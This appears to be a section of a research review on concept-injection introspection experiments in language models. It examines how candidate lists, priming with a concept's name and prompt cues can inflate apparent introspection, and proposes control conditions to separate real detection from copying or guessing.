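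The wording of a "none of the above" option can also affect how often a model chooses it. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025), GPT-3.5 answered five-option maths problems on which the last option was always correct. It scored 16.7% when that option read "Something else" and 32.3% when it read "None of the above". With eleven options, the scores were 11.3% and 12.0%, respectively. A low rate of "none" answers may therefore reflect the option's wording more than the model's knowledge.

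Training can shift a model's preference for or against "None of the above" without removing its difficulty with the option. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions with and without a correct "None of the above". Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was correct, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was a distractor. Part of the improvement probably came from the model choosing the option more often.

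The researcher can inject "love" and show two versions of the same list, one with "love" and one with "a concept not on this list" in its place. A model that represents love precisely should choose "love" from the first list and the replacement from the second. A model that chooses "friendship" from the second list may represent love only roughly, but the exam results suggest that it may instead represent love well and tend to avoid options like the replacement. The researcher can estimate that tendency by putting a passage about love in the text, showing the same two lists, and wording the question to include concepts in the text. Near-synonyms cause problems here too. For example, Tam and colleagues excluded a question whose correct answer was "a fetus", because removing that answer made "an embryo" a defensible choice.

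## How naming the candidates can prompt the answer

A model that can't name an injected concept on its own may still pick it from a list. Part of the reason is that guessing becomes easier, since a random choice among nine concepts is right one time in nine. The list can also help in three other ways:

| What the list does | What to expect if this explains the improvement | Is a correct answer evidence about the injected concept? |
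|---|---|---|
| Settles which of several synonyms counts | The improvement disappears once the researcher accepts synonyms in free naming | Yes |
| Makes the words it contains more likely | A listed word gains equally under every concept vector | No |
| Gives a faint trace of the concept something to match | A listed word gains more under its own vector than under others | Yes, although the model could not have named the concept unaided |

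### Several words for one concept

A model divides its probability among all the words that would make a good answer. If "PC" is as good an answer as "computer", each word gets only part of the probability for that idea. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in ordinary multiple-choice questions, where it arises when a researcher scores a few candidate words but accepts no synonyms.

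In an invented example, a model with the "love" vector injected gives 20% probability to "love", 15% to "affection", 10% to "romance", 25% to "music" and 30% to other words. A researcher who compares only "love" and "music" would conclude that the model favours music, although the three words for love total 45%. If the prompt names both options, the probability of "affection" and "romance" may move to "love". The correct answer is then good evidence about the injected concept, because the model's answers without the options already contained that information.

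*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition by adding up the probability that synonyms take from each option. In the example, this comes to 25 percentage points if "music" has no synonyms. According to the paper, competition cannot change the answer if the words off the list have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. Here they have 55%, and the gap is only 5 points. If "music" had 75% and "love" 20%, the remaining 5% could not reverse the order.

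Holtzman and colleagues correct for competition between synonyms by comparing each option's probability with its baseline probability for that type of task. Lift makes a similar correction by dividing a concept's accuracy by its background rate. In injection studies, synonyms probably explain little of the difference between free naming and lists, because the judges who grade free replies usually accept related words.

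### Words that gain from a mention

Language models tend to repeat words from the prompt, even irrelevant ones. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) calls this contextual entrainment. The researchers put other text before unfinished statements, such as one about the colour of the inside of a banana. Models gave words from that text significantly higher logits and probabilities as answers. This happened even with random words from a collection of English texts, though false statements had a much larger effect. In an example from *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), irrelevant context makes "Tokyo" a more likely answer to a question whose correct answer is Beijing.

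*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the effect on a word w as a change in its log-probability:

gain(w) = log p(w | context, question) − log p(w | question)

If listing the candidates raises the probability of "bread" from 0.1% to 0.4%, its log probability rises by the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. If every candidate gained equally, their ranking would stay the same, and they would only move up relative to words not on the list. Unequal gains would favor some candidates over others for reasons unrelated to the injection.

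The size of the effect is hard to predict for a new model. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) reports that it grows with model size in some kinds of context and shrinks in others. A researcher therefore has to measure it on the model under test, for example by comparing each candidate's score in clean runs with and without the list.

### A trace too faint to produce the word

A person may recognise a name that they could not recall, and something similar could happen with an injected concept. Suppose that "apple" has a logit of 6 in free naming and each of nine candidate concepts has a logit of 2. Injecting "love" raises its logit to 4, which is not enough to beat "apple". A list of the nine candidates then adds 3 to each of them:

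| Word | Free naming, love injected | List, love injected | List, clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple (not listed) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Love | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Each other candidate | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The model now answers "love", but only if the researcher has injected it. Listing the candidates boosted them all by the same amount, so the list revealed this difference but did not create it. The correct answer here is evidence that the activations contained information about love. It does not show that the model recognised this information as the effect of an injection, since a trace of the concept can persist and match an entry on the list without being recognised.

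With digit labels, the model has to match the trace to an entry and then give that entry's number. The entry for "love" should still gain more under the "love" vector than under the vectors for bread or fear.

### Putting the concept's name in the conversation

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald tested what happens when the conversation already contains the right answer. In their usual prompt, the researcher explains the experiment, the model replies "Ok." and the researcher asks whether it detects an injected thought. In the priming experiment, they replaced "Ok." with the name of the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread." The injection began after this reply, just before the question, so the model first processed the name as ordinary text.

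The name helped both models identify the concept. The table shows the largest improvement on each measure:

| Model | Measure | Injection layer | With "Ok." | With the concept's name | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Correct naming | 35 | 6.1% | 23.8% | 17.7 points |
| Qwen3-235B | Detection | 75 | 22.7% | 34.1% | 11.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Correct naming | 40 | 8.1% | 17.4% | 9.3 points |
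| Llama 3.1 405B | Detection | 40 | 28.7% | 36.5% | 7.8 points |

Correct naming improved more than detection at every layer in both models, and at layer 85 in Qwen, detection fell from 3.6% to 1.6%. Without an injection, the name never led either model to claim to have detected a thought. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models first detect that something is unusual and then work out the content by other means.

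Synonyms can't explain the extra correct names, because the judge accepted related words whether or not the concept's name appeared in the conversation. Two explanations remain. The name may have helped the model recognize a faint trace of the concept, or the model may have detected a disturbance and then named the most conspicuous word in the conversation. The clean runs can't distinguish between these explanations, because the models reported no injected thought in them and so didn't name one.

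A mismatched name would help. The researcher would write "Bread." and then inject "love". Lederman and Mahowald report no such runs, so in their experiment the name always matched the injected concept. The control would separate these two invented models:

| Name in the conversation | Injected concept | Copying model says "bread" | Matching model says "bread" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bread | 6% | 6% |
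| Bread | Bread | 24% | 24% |
| Bread | Love | 24% | 0% |

The copying model repeats the earlier word whatever the researcher injects. The word helps the matching model only if it fits the injection. Both models produce the first two rows, which resemble Qwen's actual results at layer 35.

If Llama copies the name, it does so only some of the time. At layer 40, it gave the right name in about 28% of its claimed detections with "Ok." and about 48% with the concept's name, assuming both rates in the table are shares of the same replies. Even with the answer in the conversation, Llama gave a wrong or vague description after about half of its claims.

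The missing control matters more for concept tests than for the paper's own argument that detection and naming are separable. A cue that affects one much more than the other supports that argument even if the model is copying. In the priming experiment, the cue changed with the target, so a model could answer correctly more often just by copying the cue. A list of candidates, however, contains the same words whichever concept the researcher injects, so if all the listed concepts are targets equally often, copying from the list can't raise average accuracy above chance.

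### A prompt that pushes one concept

The prompt-only runs in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, which did not alter the model's activations, used a far stronger cue than a single word. Before the instructions, the researchers placed about 20 sentences telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept, that it must mention the concept in every response and that the concept was "the key to happiness". They tested 32 concepts, including sushi and patience, with 500 samples for each.

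In one version, the model could answer only that the researcher had injected a thought or that they had not. Four of the five models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, frequently called the textual push an injection. The range was wide, as the rates of "injected" answers for three of the models show:

| Model | Clean run | Concept injected | Concept pushed in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
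| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often after the textual push as after a real injection, even though the injected runs used the layer and strength that worked best. Llama-3.1-8B reported one about equally often in both cases. For these models, a report of an injected thought is poor evidence of where the concept came from.

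Neither answer accurately described the textual push, so the model may have used "injected" to mean that something unusual had happened. When the researchers added a third answer for manipulation of the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B chose "no intervention" in about half of the clean runs, but it divided its answers roughly evenly among the three both after an injection and after a textual push. In a conversational version of the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B did somewhat better, answering "injected" in 40.2% of injected runs and 17.3% of runs with the textual push. But it also chose prompt manipulation more often after an injection (37.6%) than after a textual push (27.7%).

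The rates above show that text alone can make a model mention a concept and claim that someone injected it. They aren't estimates of the effect of a concept list, which is a much milder cue because it names each concept once, without any instruction to talk about them. If a list has a weaker effect of the same kind, it could make the model less likely to choose the none option, even in clean runs. That would raise the naming rate and, with it, the chance rate.

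### Asking about one named concept

In the blog post *Introspection or entropy?*, Agastya Sridharan asked models yes-or-no questions that named one concept, such as "do you detect an injected thought about masquerades?", and injected either that concept or a different one, such as oceans. The test covered 50 concepts and 14 open-weight models from five families, with injections at seven depths and five strengths. For each named concept, the mismatches were the five concepts whose vectors differed most from its own.

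The score compares how far each kind of injection moves the model towards "yes", measured in logits against a clean run with the same question:

mismatch gap = shift with the named concept injected − shift with another concept injected

Both parts of the calculation use a prompt that contains the same name, so any boost from the mention cancels out. A general push towards "yes" also cancels out if both injections cause it equally. If the name had helped the models match a trace of the concept, they should have answered "yes" more often to right names than to wrong ones. *Introspection or entropy?* reports no statistically significant difference between the two rates for any model.

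The negative result is informative because even a model with only a rough idea of the injected concept should have been able to tell concepts as different as oceans and masquerades apart. However, if the averages include layers and strengths at which the injection had no useful effect, they could hide a gap at the best settings. The test also used the final output, whereas Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more information about the concept two layers earlier.

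A list may also detect smaller differences than a yes-or-no question. If an injection adds 3 logits to "yes" for any named concept and another 0.2 for the right one, the model will answer "yes" to nearly everything or "no" to nearly everything, depending on how strongly it favored "no" before the injection. On a list, a boost shared by all the concepts does not affect their ranking, so an extra 0.2 logits can decide a close choice. Sridharan reduced this problem by comparing logits rather than answers, but the extra boost for the right concept still has to stand out from the variation between concepts.

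The researcher could also replace the list with the one-candidate question, asking about love, bread and each of the other concepts in separate copies of the same altered conversation. To remove default preferences, they would subtract each question's average "yes" score under the other vectors from its score in this conversation, then compare the results. Each prompt would name only one candidate, so the candidates could not influence one another.

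### Safeguards against priming

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined three safeguards in their list test: the model answered with a digit, the injection ended before the list appeared, and the list named every candidate once. They did not repeat the test with each safeguard removed in turn, so their results don't show how much each one contributes.

Asking for a digit prevents mentions of "love" from directly making that word a more likely answer, but mentioning a digit can have the same effect on that digit. The document on how models can introspect refers to "Claude Opus 4 and 4.1", which adds two 4s to the prompt beyond those in the list. If this makes the model more likely to answer "4", it favours whichever concept has that number. Shuffling the list spreads the advantage across concepts, but five orders are too few to spread it evenly.

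Ending the injection early keeps the vector from directly altering the activations for the list entries. If it stayed active, it would be added to the entries for both "bread" and "love", and to the token where the model forms its answer. Lederman and Mahowald tested ending the injection early only in free naming, where it made the model mention the right concept less often at later layers. A comparable test with a list would keep the digits and the shuffling the same and change only the point at which the injection stops.

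Naming every candidate once removes the advantage of extra mentions if the rest of the prompt is neutral. None of the background documents used by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues contains any of the nine concept words, but related words can still act as cues. Their poetic description of the injection refers to "a note that continues to resonate", which might favour "music". Even a small cue could matter, because with the correct description and the document on introspection, the "music" vector raised the choice of "music" by only about six percentage points compared with the other vectors. A cue that is the same in every run should mainly raise the background rate for "music", which is another reason to report background rates separately for each prompt.

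Asking the model to name the concept without the list, as well as to choose it from the list, directly measures how much the list helps. The two questions should go to separate copies of the altered conversation, because a model that has just written "apple" might choose "apple" or something related from the list to stay consistent. Two correct answers are evidence that the model did not need the list. If only the choice from the list is correct, the model may have represented the concept faintly, picked up a cue from the list or guessed correctly by chance.

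Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do not report asking the model to name the concept freely before showing it the list. Lindsey's test comes close, since the list was hidden from the model, which answered freely before a judge chose from the candidates. Hahami and colleagues tried both free naming and a list on Llama-3.1-8B, but their strict judging and small number of trials make the comparison unreliable.

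Researchers can measure the effect of a cue by mentioning a wrong option before the list. For example, they could inject "love", mention "music" before the list, and compare how often the model picks each word with and without the mention. If the mention makes the model choose "music" much more often, the test is sensitive to cues, and a correct answer after a mention of the target would mean little. If the model keeps choosing "love", the injected information is strong enough to outweigh that cue. Neither Pearson-Vogel and colleagues nor Lederman and Mahowald report this control. Sridharan's test with mismatched names is the closest equivalent, but it measures whether the model accepts a wrong concept, not whether it prefers that concept to the right one when both are listed.
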